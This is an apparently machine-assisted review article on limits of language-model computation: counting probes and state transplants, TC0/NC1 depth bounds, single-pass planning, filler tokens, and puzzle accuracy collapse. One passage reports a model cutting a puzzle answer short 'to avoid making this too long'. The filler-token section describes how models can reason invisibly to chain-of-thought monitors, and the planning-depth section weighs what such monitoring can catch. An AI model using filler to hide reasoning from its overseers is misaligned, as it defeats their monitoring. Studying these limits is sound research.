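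Dai and Fan conclude that a weakened signal of the count's size survives in early layers, but later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer. This revises their claim in an earlier version of the study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), that the linear signal disappears where counting fails. They had based that claim mainly on one model, Gemma 3 27B.

The surviving signal is weaker evidence of a read-out failure than it seems. In a list of identical items, the text gets longer as the count increases, so an early layer could represent length even if the model hadn't counted anything. Probing an untrained network would help check this.

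The weakening signal is also ambiguous, because the probes were trained only on lists within the model's capacity. If the hidden states for longer lists keep changing in an orderly way but along a curve, a linear probe will misread them even though the information is still there. Probes trained on lists beyond the limit could test this.

Dai and Fan did separate count from length in another test, by mixing the target items with other symbols. New probes recovered both quantities, along nearly independent directions. The models answered correctly only 10% to 48% of the time, even for counts well within their capacity for identical items. In four of the six models, the probes came within one of the correct count more often than the model did, but they gave the exact count more often in only three, by 3 to 16 percentage points.

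This is some evidence that the models have information they don't use. It also suggests that part of their success on identical items comes from converting the length of the text into a count, a shortcut that fails once other symbols are present. Not every model depends on this shortcut. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted up to 326 target digits scattered among other digits, close to its capacity for identical items.

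### Edits that change the answer

Dai and Fan first intervened on the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its reply. They moved that token's state along the probe's direction to where it would be for a different count, but this almost never changed the answer.

Replacing the whole state at the last layer with one from another list did transfer the first token of that list's answer. The transfer worked just as well when Dai and Fan reset the part the probe reads to its original value. So at this layer, the model's answer depends on something other than the number the probe found. In most of the models, the answer passed through directions linked to the output weights for numbers. The same directions carried the answer when a model only had to copy or look up a number, so they aren't specific to counting.

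Editing the items' own states was more successful. Dai and Fan shifted the running count at every item from a chosen point onwards, as if the model had already seen up to eight more or fewer items. In a middle layer of three models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B), the answer changed by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to or subtracted from the count. Random changes of the same size had less effect. The other three models hardly responded, and past the limit the shift had almost no effect in any of the six models.

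The clearest evidence comes from copying the states of the last few items in one list into another list. Suppose the first list has 20 items and the second has 12. The researcher copies the states of the last eight items in the longer list into the last eight positions of the shorter one, from layer 8 upwards, and leaves the text unchanged. The researcher then adds three items to the shorter list and asks for the total. The answer will be 15 if the model counts the items in the text again, and 23 if it continues from the copied states.

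On lists that Dai and Fan hadn't used to develop the method, gpt-oss-20b gave the total expected from the transplant in 10 of 13 cases. Gemma 4 26B did so in 9 of 20 cases, with a window of twelve items, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Putting back a list's own states, or inserting states from another list with the same count, changed nothing.

These results show that, within the limit, the three models build up a count across the items and use it to answer. But the transplants don't explain why counting fails past the limit, and none of the edits made a model count correctly there. The failure looks partly like a read-out problem, because some information about size remains. It could also be a representational problem, since no probe found a reliable exact count past the limit.

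Dai and Fan also tried the transplant on a task without counting. Gemma 4 26B read where several objects started and how two swaps moved them. The transplanted states came from a history with a different first swap. Gemma then placed the affected objects according to that other history in 28% to 59% of its answers, depending on the version of the task. When Dai and Fan put its own states back instead, the range was 13% to 39%. The smallest difference was 47% against 39%. Gemma still reported the real first swap correctly every time. With reasoning on, it went through the swaps again and placed the object correctly in 38 of 39 cases.

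### Letter counts and failed logins

Smaller models show a similar pattern when they count letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* trained probes on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, whose own answers were close to chance. At most layers, probes on a word's last token were more than 80% accurate at identifying how often a letter occurred in the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, so some of the information didn't reach the position where the model produces its answer.

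To find where the model starts to favor the wrong answer, the paper uses a "logit lens", which applies the model's output weights to hidden states from earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention mechanism in the last layer shifted about 9% of the probability away from the right answer, and the small network after it shifted another 8%. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all the effect came from the last small network, which shifted about 7.5%.

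The paper describes this effect as suppression of the correct answer, but measured it only on questions the model got wrong. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to nearly every question, so its last layers may just favour "1", which would help when a word contains the letter once.

The probe scores should also be read with caution, because the probes may have learned which tokens tend to go with which counts. No word was in both the training and test sets, but different words can share tokens. Probes on single tokens are better evidence because their training and test sets had no tokens in common. In Qwen2.5-3B, these probes were more than 90% accurate in the first layers.

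Letter counting is stronger evidence that a model can fail to use information it has, because the exact count often remains readable when the answer is wrong. For identical items past the limit, the probes found only an approximate count. Dai and Fan's transplants are better evidence of what a model uses, because they changed the answer by a predictable amount.

When a probe misreads a count, the hidden states may contain a definite wrong number, or they may contain no count, so that the probe's output is only a guess. A split-half test helps distinguish these cases by training two new probes on separate halves of the data and comparing their outputs on the examples the original probe got wrong. If the hidden states contain a wrong number, both probes should usually find it. If they contain no count, the probes should often disagree.

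An informal experiment applied this test to Qwen2.5-1.5B as it read about 4,000 simulated login sessions. Three failed attempts locked the account, but the text never stated this. A probe identified the session's state 88.6% of the time, but when the order of events mattered, it distinguished two failures from a locked account only 50.8% of the time, close to chance. The two new probes agreed on only 34% of the original probe's errors, even though the original had been 79% to 93% confident in them. Its errors are therefore poor evidence that the model had counted wrongly.

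The disagreement doesn't prove that the count was missing, because a weak signal could also produce it. The errors also weren't completely random, since the probe read "locked" more often when more uneventful turns followed the second failure. This may be because little can happen in a locked session, so a probe could learn that a long quiet stretch usually means the account is locked.

### Does counting measure a more general ability?

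Dai and Fan suggest that counting is the simplest case of what they call task modeling, the ability to keep a running summary that depends on every step and that no single piece of the text records. A model working on a long research problem might need this ability to take account of everything it has ruled out. They present this as a hypothesis and say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

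Dai and Fan's main evidence is a correlation with METR's time horizons. Models that count further tend to complete longer tasks, but that could be because better models do better at most things. They therefore controlled for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among 24 models, those that counted further than their index predicted also tended to have longer horizons than it predicted. The partial correlation was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.87. Dai and Fan found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, but it remained significant after they corrected for the screening.

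Seventeen of the 24 models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models from the same company often share data and methods, so they aren't independent cases. Model size could also affect both measures. Capacity correlates with total parameter count at 0.69 across 103 models, but Dai and Fan couldn't control for size in the METR comparison because most of those models' sizes aren't public. Adding capacity to the index didn't clearly improve time-horizon predictions for developers left out of the fit.

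Some models fit the hypothesis poorly. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed at about 600. GPT-5.6 Sol counts to about 95, slightly less than GPT-5, yet its horizon is about five times as long by METR's standard method. METR doesn't consider that figure robust, but the difference is large.

A more direct test is to give a model a second task while it counts. If both tasks draw on the same ability, counting should get worse. Dai and Fan ran five scans per condition in two models. Following a chain of links lowered Claude Sonnet 5's average capacity from 95 to 63, while two control tasks lowered it only to 85 and 88. In Gemini 3.7 Flash, a grid puzzle lowered the average from 357 to 291, but this wasn't clearly different from 324 with a control text of the same length. Another task had seemed to reduce capacity by 36% in Gemini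 and 28% in Sonnet 5 after one scan each, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the test.

The result for Sonnet 5 also doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Dai and Fan cite following chains of links as a task that doesn't require task modeling, because the model can write down where it is. Interference from such a task suggests that doing two things at once hurts performance more generally. Sonnet 5 also lost count at 64 in one ordinary scan, so the second task may have made an occasional early failure more common.

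Dai and Fan also tested how many swaps models could follow in the object-tracking task. With reasoning off, models that counted further tended to follow more swaps, with a correlation of 0.66 across 22 models. Without the five Anthropic models, the correlation fell to 0.31. In the 13 models tested both ways, reasoning raised the number of swaps they could follow by a median factor of 4.6, but raised counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07. This fits the idea that written notes help when each step has its own text. Without notes, a model has to combine all the swaps in a single pass, which can perform only a mathematically limited number of such steps.

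## What a model can compute in a single pass

A model can track only a limited number of swaps in a single pass because each layer needs the output of the layer below. If each swap took one layer, a model with sixty layers could track at most sixty swaps. A longer prompt gives every layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

Models can process more than one swap per layer, because some of the work on later swaps can be done before the earlier ones are finished. Theorists compare transformers with circuits to find out how many more.

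### Circuits of limited depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each computing a yes-or-no value from other such values. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many steps must happen in sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews what theorists know about which circuits can reproduce a transformer's computation.

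TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are "yes") and can take any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Deciding whether a text contains more a's than b's is in TC0 because a circuit can check all the letters at the same time.

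In the class NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the circuit's depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of levels. NC1 contains every problem in TC0. Theorists widely believe it also contains harder ones, but nobody has proved this.

### Following five cups

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the shell game to illustrate state tracking, which means working out the final state of something after a series of changes. Suppose there are five cups with a ball under the cup in position 1, and someone swaps positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5. The ball moves to position 3, then 5, then 2. In reverse order, the same swaps leave it in position 3. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to locate the ball, although a similar shortcut works for adding numbers, where order doesn't matter.

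The obvious method takes one step per swap. A faster one merges neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement. Add a fourth swap to the list, of positions 1 and 4. One part of a circuit can merge the first two swaps while another part merges the last two, and the next level then merges the two results:

| Starting position | After the first two swaps | After all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
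| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

Each round of merging halves the number of rearrangements, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps. Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a small circuit of fixed depth can do each merge. The problem is therefore in NC1. Merging ten at a time would take only three rounds, but the number of rounds would still grow with the length of the list.

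No known method for five cups uses the same number of rounds for every list of swaps. Merrill and colleagues cite a classical result that any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a series of swaps among five objects. A method with a fixed number of rounds would have constant depth, so it would put all of NC1 inside TC0. Such a method does exist for four or fewer cups, because their possible rearrangements have a simpler algebraic structure.

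### What the theorem says about transformers

Suppose a transformer has a fixed number of layers and, for an input of length n, represents each internal number with a number of bits proportional to log n. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no single setting of its weights lets it follow the five cups through swap sequences of every length in a single pass.

Theorists have proved that fixed depth and limited precision keep a single pass inside TC0. Only the claim that the cup problem lies outside TC0 depends on the unproven conjecture. The precision assumption is reasonable, since log n is only about 20 bits for a million tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that unlimited precision could make transformers much more powerful but is widely considered unrealistic.

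The theorem is about tracking swaps in sequences of every length, including ones far longer than any real test. If a transformer used one layer for each round of merging in pairs, thirty layers would be enough for about a billion swaps. The theorem implies that such a model fails eventually, but not at a length that anyone would test, so it doesn't explain why a model with dozens of layers would lose track after twelve swaps.

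*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a sequence of rearrangements trained transformers can track. Each symbol in the sequence stands for one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model has to give the combined result. Training supplied the correct running result at every position, so a lack of feedback can't explain the failures. Models with two layers kept track for about 8 symbols, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110.

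Processing one symbol per layer would let models with 2, 4 and 8 layers handle sequences of 2, 4 and 8 symbols, while merging symbols in pairs would let them handle 4, 16 and 256. The measured lengths grow roughly with the square of the number of layers, though three model sizes are too few to establish a rule. Depth clearly affects the length a model can handle, but so does what the model learned.

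A model may fail even on problems the theorem doesn't rule out. A constant-depth circuit exists for another set of 60 operations, but models without a chain of thought hadn't learned that circuit in training and got only a quarter of the 128-symbol problems right.

For the same reason, one of the study's results for larger models supports the theory less than it seems to. He, Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations (guessing gives 1.7%). This is probably not an expressivity limit, because models this deep should easily handle four steps, and they did equally badly on operations for which constant-depth circuits exist.

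### Architectures that can keep track

The theorem applies to transformers but not to all language models. A recurrent layer updates its memory once per token, so the number of successive updates grows with the length of the text. But many recurrent layers, including Mamba's, use updates that are too simple to track the cups.

Merrill and colleagues use a layer that can. In simplified form, each update multiplies the memory by

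I − 2kkᵀ,

where I leaves the memory unchanged and k is a direction that depends on the current token. If the memory holds two numbers (x, y) and k is (1, −1)/√2, the result is (y, x), which is exactly a swap. Without the factor of 2, both numbers become (x + y)/2, and the layer loses the information about which was which.

A transformer trained on short programs that repeatedly reassign five variables quickly lost accuracy as the number of updates grew. A recurrent network and a transformer-recurrent hybrid, trained on the same programs, stayed nearly perfect at every length tested. Without the factor of 2, the recurrent network got only 21% right after 64 updates, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five values.

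Recurrent networks are limited too, because a fixed-size memory can't hold an arbitrarily long list for later recall. The hybrid did well on both tasks and on a third that combined them.

### How a chain of thought lifts the bound

When a transformer writes a token, information from its last layer returns to its first. A model that writes the arrangement of the cups after every swap needs to work out only one swap in each pass. The chain has to grow with the problem, though. Kolaitis and Sengupta list what different lengths allow, assuming precision proportional to log n and, for the longer chains, an idealized form of attention:

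| Tokens in the chain, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that requires more than quadratic time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

He, Fan and colleagues trained small models with a chain that gave the running result for every symbol, and the models solved problems of every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance level.

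They also trained models to write only some of the running results, but those models stayed at chance. The theory doesn't imply this failure, because a chain that includes only every second result still grows with the input, and a four-layer transformer can combine far more than two symbols in one pass. The shorter chains seem to have been harder to learn from. Even a complete chain guarantees only that the right weights exist, not that training will find them. The next section covers how written reasoning fails in practice.

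### A boundary that the architecture predicts

For some architectures, researchers can calculate in advance how many steps a problem needs. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, built small networks that apply one layer repeatedly, for a number of steps the user chooses at run time. One task was to decide whether a path of one-way links connects two points. Chen restricted attention so that each point could exchange information only with points directly linked to it. Information then crosses at most one link per step, so a path of N links needs at least N steps.

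The results match this prediction. Chen trained the network on paths of up to five links, using five to eight steps. On paths of up to eight links, its accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect with N or more steps, and at chance with N − 1 steps.

On paths of ten links, accuracy fell to chance even with plenty of steps, which the restriction on attention doesn't predict. Networks with twice as many numbers in each hidden state averaged 84% on these paths, so the failure was partly due to the size of the network.

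The known limit also revealed a shortcut in some networks that Chen trained to answer correctly after every step instead of only after the last. On paths of twelve links, these networks were right 65% to 69% of the time after a single step, when no information could have travelled that far. They had probably learned to use a clue such as how densely the points were linked. None of them learned to solve paths of ten links.

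Chen also ran tests without the restriction on attention, using nested logical expressions and family relationships described in sentences. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of steps. Ordinary language models are closer to this case because each token can attend to any earlier one. Their architecture therefore doesn't set a sharp minimum number of steps.

### How far models can plan without writing

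*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many steps ahead language models can plan in a single pass. The test uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of the links and the name of one branch's endpoint, and must name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace every link between the endpoint and the centre.

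The difficulty parameter is depth, the number of points on each branch. Xu and colleagues trained each model at a single depth and gave it feedback only on the final answer. They counted a depth as within a model's capacity if the model did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of branches, which is a much lower standard than mastery.

An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters reached a depth of three. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are at least thousands of times larger, reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, reached five without examples and seven with a few solved examples in the prompt. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, which might go deeper than seven with training.

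Models that had learned to solve five-step problems stayed above chance on problems of up to eight steps, but training directly on six, seven or eight steps never raised any model above chance. The models could apply a strategy to longer problems than the ones they could discover it from.

The likely reason is that partial progress doesn't improve the model's answers. If a model traces a six-link path back by only three links, it still can't identify the right branch and does no better than guessing. Training therefore has little to reinforce until the whole strategy works. On a shorter path, the model must get fewer steps right at once, and after learning to move back one link, it can repeat the operation a few more times.

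The errors support this account. When Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models beyond their training depth, many wrong answers were points on the correct branch but too far from the centre. This was true of 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors, as if the model had traced the path back but stopped early. A guessing model would have named points on other branches more often.

Neither limit seems to be a limit on what the architecture can express. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least fifteen steps ahead in one pass after training on a mixture of short and long problems. They also taught models to write out the path backwards, and the models could then solve twenty-step problems after only twenty training updates. By gradually removing the written steps, they trained the small transformer to plan six steps without writing them out, twice as many as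 it had learned to plan without this training.

Xu and colleagues see the results as encouraging for researchers who monitor models by reading their chains of thought, since a model that can't plan far silently has to write its plan down. But that inference depends on how the model was trained. Developers train their models on a mixture of easy and hard problems, which is closer to the conditions under which small transformers learned to plan fifteen steps ahead.

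### Problems that models solve without working

Planning on a star graph is an artificial task, so it helps to have other measures of what models can do when they have to answer immediately. One is GPT-5.5's three-minute time horizon without a chain of thought, mentioned earlier.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests. Opus solved 91% of them when it could reason first and 45% when it had to answer immediately after a single statement of the problem. When the prompt stated each problem five times, Opus solved about half of those that would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes, by its own rough estimate of the times.

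Greenblatt then added filler, text with no bearing on the problem, between the question and the answer. Counting from 1 to 300 raised Opus's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem had the same effect, as did 300 words of meaningless Latin. When Greenblatt told the model there would be filler but didn't include any, accuracy was 46%, so the gain came from the extra tokens and not from the instructions.

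Filler doesn't help every model:

| Model | Competition problems, no filler | With filler | Arithmetic, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 51% | 47% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 53% | 53% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 29% | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32% | 33% | 16% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 18% | 15% | 14% |

Gemini's drop on arithmetic is unexplained. The changes for Qwen3 and GPT-4o are small enough to be due to chance. In the models that benefit, the gain levels off after a few hundred tokens of filler, and very long filler often reduces it.

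### Does filler contradict the theory?

In theory, filler should add parallel computation but not serial computation. Every filler position passes through the same fixed number of layers, and a dot can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, because the dot is the same whatever the model computed. Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that transformers with filler, in any amount up to a fixed power of the input length, can solve exactly the problems in TC0. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with this much filler still can't follow five cups through sequences of every length.

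Yet filler helps with some problems whose steps depend on each other. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave models questions such as "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?". Starting from 51, the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164, each from the number before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

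Brauer and colleagues used a logit lens to see what happened at the filler tokens. Without filler, the intermediate numbers appeared at the answer position, with earlier numbers in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler positions. The model was apparently doing its usual single-pass calculation across more positions, and each successive number still needed a higher layer. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each number instead appeared just before the place where the model wrote it.

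These numbers also affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues took the attention data that a model had stored for the filler in one question and inserted it into a matching question with a different intermediate value. On average, the first question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model gave that answer only 6% of the time, so it was also using other information.

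This fits the theory, because five successive numbers need far fewer layers than a large model has. The limit may instead be the number of positions that can work on the whole question. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so without filler only the few tokens after the end of the question can use all of it. That would explain why filler before the question gave no gain, and why repeating the problem helps as much as counting. If this is right, filler lets a model make better use of its existing layers.

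Filler also lets a model reason without showing it in its text, so anyone monitoring its chain of thought can miss the reasoning. The hidden states still record it. For four kinds of simple question, Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values from the hidden states at the filler positions 82% to 94% of the time, using another language model to interpret the readings.

None of these experiments tested the limit that the theory predicts. He, Fan and colleagues found that filler left Qwen3 at chance on the rotation problem, but Greenblatt's Qwen3 model hardly benefited from filler on any task. A better test would use a model that does benefit, and vary the number of dependent steps and the amount of filler separately. If depth is the limit, more filler should raise accuracy on short chains of steps, but beyond some amount it should stop lengthening the longest chain the model can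 follow.

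## Accuracy collapse in puzzles and long sequences of steps

Writing out intermediate results lets a model solve problems that need more successive steps than it has layers, but models still fail when such problems get long enough. The best-known evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. Accuracy fell to zero on all four once the puzzles were large enough. Critics argued, partly correctly, that the tests were at fault.

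### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The difficulty parameter is the size of the puzzle, N.

| Puzzle | Task | N | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, using only forward slides and jumps | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
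| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Actor-agent pairs | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

The Tower of Hanoi grows fastest. To move N disks, a player has to move the top N − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the other N − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves M therefore follows

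M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives 3 moves for two disks, 7 for three and 2^N − 1 in general. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them. A solution could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made it wrong. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. They also tested o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

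### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, every model scored zero, although the reasoning models' accuracy reached zero at a larger puzzle size. The same three ranges appeared when Shojaee and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens, so models with shorter answers got more attempts.

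Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text changed along with its accuracy. With one to four disks, it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. With five to seven, its attempts got slightly better as it continued. With eight or more, hardly any of its attempts were right at any stage.

The most surprising result is that models began to reason less near the puzzle size where their accuracy collapsed. Until then they had written more as the puzzles grew, and most of them were still far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign of an inherent limit on how much models can gain from extra computation. The drop is good evidence that the models left much of their token budget unused, but not that using it would have failed, because nobody made the models continue. They may have learned in training that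 long attempts at such problems seldom succeed, or they may have been cutting short a long, repetitive answer.

### Did the models run out of room?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) raises the possibility that the models couldn't fit their answers within their token limit. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, a solution for fifteen disks would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. Twelve disks would take about 41,000, leaving some 23,000 for reasoning, but thirteen would not fit.

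This objection holds for the largest towers, and the revised Apple paper leaves out everything above twelve disks. But the objection doesn't explain why models already failed at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models decide to stop early. He cites a replication attempt in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

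A model that stops early leaves an incomplete list of legal moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Deliberate abbreviation may explain some failures, but it can't explain illegal moves that early in the sequence.

### Puzzles with no solution

In the original study, River Crossing included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Lawsen points out that these have no solution, so the models scored zero for not solving them.

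He is right, and the revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, on the grounds that larger ones need a bigger boat, which changes their structure. But the boat's size also changes within the remaining puzzles. It holds two people for up to three pairs and three people for four or five, so River Crossing still varies more than one property at a time.

The correction doesn't remove the collapse, because most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in eleven crossings. Some of these failures may come from misunderstanding the rule about agents. In one transcript with only two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that "the constraint is not clear to me" and later objected to a position that broke no rule. Testing the models with a reworded rule would show how much of the failure comes from misreading it.

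### What the number of moves measures

Lawsen also objects to using solution length as a measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, so a longer solution takes more steps but not much more reasoning. Blocks World solutions are much shorter, but the original instructions asked for the fewest possible moves. No fast general method is known for finding such solutions, so a model that followed the instructions would have been solving a harder problem than the one the simulator checked.

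The objection is sound for comparisons between puzzles. Models solved Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves more than half the time, yet failed at River Crossing puzzles of 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues agree that length doesn't predict difficulty across puzzles, and say they use it mainly to track a model's performance within a single puzzle. They suspect that models have seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

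The need to search is a poor explanation for the River Crossing failures, though. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have only 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements, many of which break the rule, and a model with 64,000 tokens could list them all.

Counting disks instead of moves also makes the Hanoi collapse look more abrupt than it may be. If every move is equally likely to be wrong, each extra disk roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves seven disks 80% of the time would solve eight 64% of the time, nine 41%, ten 17% and eleven 3%.

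DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern. It solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of samples and the nine-disk puzzle in none. If its error rate per move were constant, it would solve nine disks in about 3% of samples, and a set of 25 samples would contain no successes about 40% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit less well, because it got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. This suggests that its error rate per move rose with the size of the puzzle.

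### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he says he ran too few trials for a firm statistical result.

Answering with a program shows that the models know the method, so their Hanoi failures don't come from being unable to find it. It is weaker evidence that they can reason through a longer puzzle. The same program works for three disks or fifteen, so asking for it removes the number of disks as a source of difficulty. Writing it is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model can reproduce it from memory.

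In a roughly opposite test, Shojaee and colleagues had put the method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, this would be expected if the models already knew the method. To address that objection, the revised paper adds the same test for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where accuracy again did not improve.

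The Checker Jumping test is weaker than it looks because the prompt describes a search that tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck, rather than a list of steps. Carrying out this search by hand can take far more steps than the solution contains. A rule that gives the next move directly would have tested more fairly whether models can follow instructions.

### Removing the random choice of tokens

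Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling causes the collapse, since a model that picks its tokens partly at random has more chances to pick a bad one in a long list. They set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. Its accuracy still collapsed on every puzzle, and on the Tower of Hanoi it reached zero at eight disks instead of nine.

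In Blocks World the difference was much larger. With four blocks, R1 scored zero at temperature zero but 44.1% with random sampling, and with random sampling it didn't collapse completely until thirty blocks. So the claim that collapse comes at roughly the same point either way doesn't hold for this puzzle. The likely reason is that a model gives nearly the same answer every time at temperature zero. Each size of Blocks World is a single fixed puzzle, so the test at four blocks amounts to little more than one attempt, and R1 could easily fail one attempt at a puzzle it usually gets wrong.

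The test shows that random sampling isn't the only cause of failure, but it doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because the most likely token can also be a wrong move.

Collapse also occurs in short puzzles, which gives Shojaee and colleagues a better reply to both the sampling and output-length objections. The checkers puzzle takes 24 moves with four checkers of each colour, and River Crossing takes 11 with three pairs. R1's success rate with eight disks implies that it gets about 99.3% of Hanoi moves right. At that rate it would solve a 24-move puzzle 85% of the time and an 11-move puzzle 93% of the time.

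The term "collapse" covers at least two kinds of failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, models use the right method but make mistakes carrying it out. In Checker Jumping and River Crossing, they seem unable to find a legal sequence of moves, or to apply the rules consistently while searching for one. Checkers can't move backwards, so a single bad move can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

### Newer models on nine graded tasks

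*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine tasks, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and three of Apple's puzzles. Each task has five or six levels of difficulty. The six models tested included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A program checked each answer against the rules of the task. The study distinguishes wrong answers from "collapse", where the model gives no complete answer that the program can read. This distinction is useful given the dispute about abbreviated answers. Nearly half of Kimi K2's results were collapses, while GPT-5 Pro had almost none and solved about 80% of the tasks.

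Average success fell most steeply between levels three and four. All six models solved the first three levels of a two-jug water-measuring task, but only Gemini solved the fourth and none solved the fifth. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini and DeepSeek got through level four. GPT-5 Pro did best at finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, succeeding up to level six.

These results show that newer models also fail on harder versions of such tasks, but they are weak evidence that the failure is abrupt. The text does not give the puzzle sizes at each level or the number of attempts. If level three of the Tower of Hanoi has five disks and level four has ten, the number of moves rises from 31 to 1,023, and a constant error rate per move would produce a steep fall in accuracy. Utsho and colleagues also treat abrupt failure as a sign that models match patterns instead of following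 a procedure, but a model that followed the right procedure with occasional slips would fail just as steeply across these levels.

In Checker Jumping, a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour, but the published checking procedure requires only that the space it jumps over is occupied, so some illegal solutions could have passed. The study's explanation of which tasks are hardest also conflicts with its results. It describes Rubik's Cube as one of the tasks where models often fail earliest, but all six models solved its first three levels, and DeepSeek solved the sixth.

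### Carrying out a plan that is already given

Puzzles like these test planning and execution together. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of several common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its value and adds that value to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, a model given "apple" and then "chair" should answer 12 and then 7.

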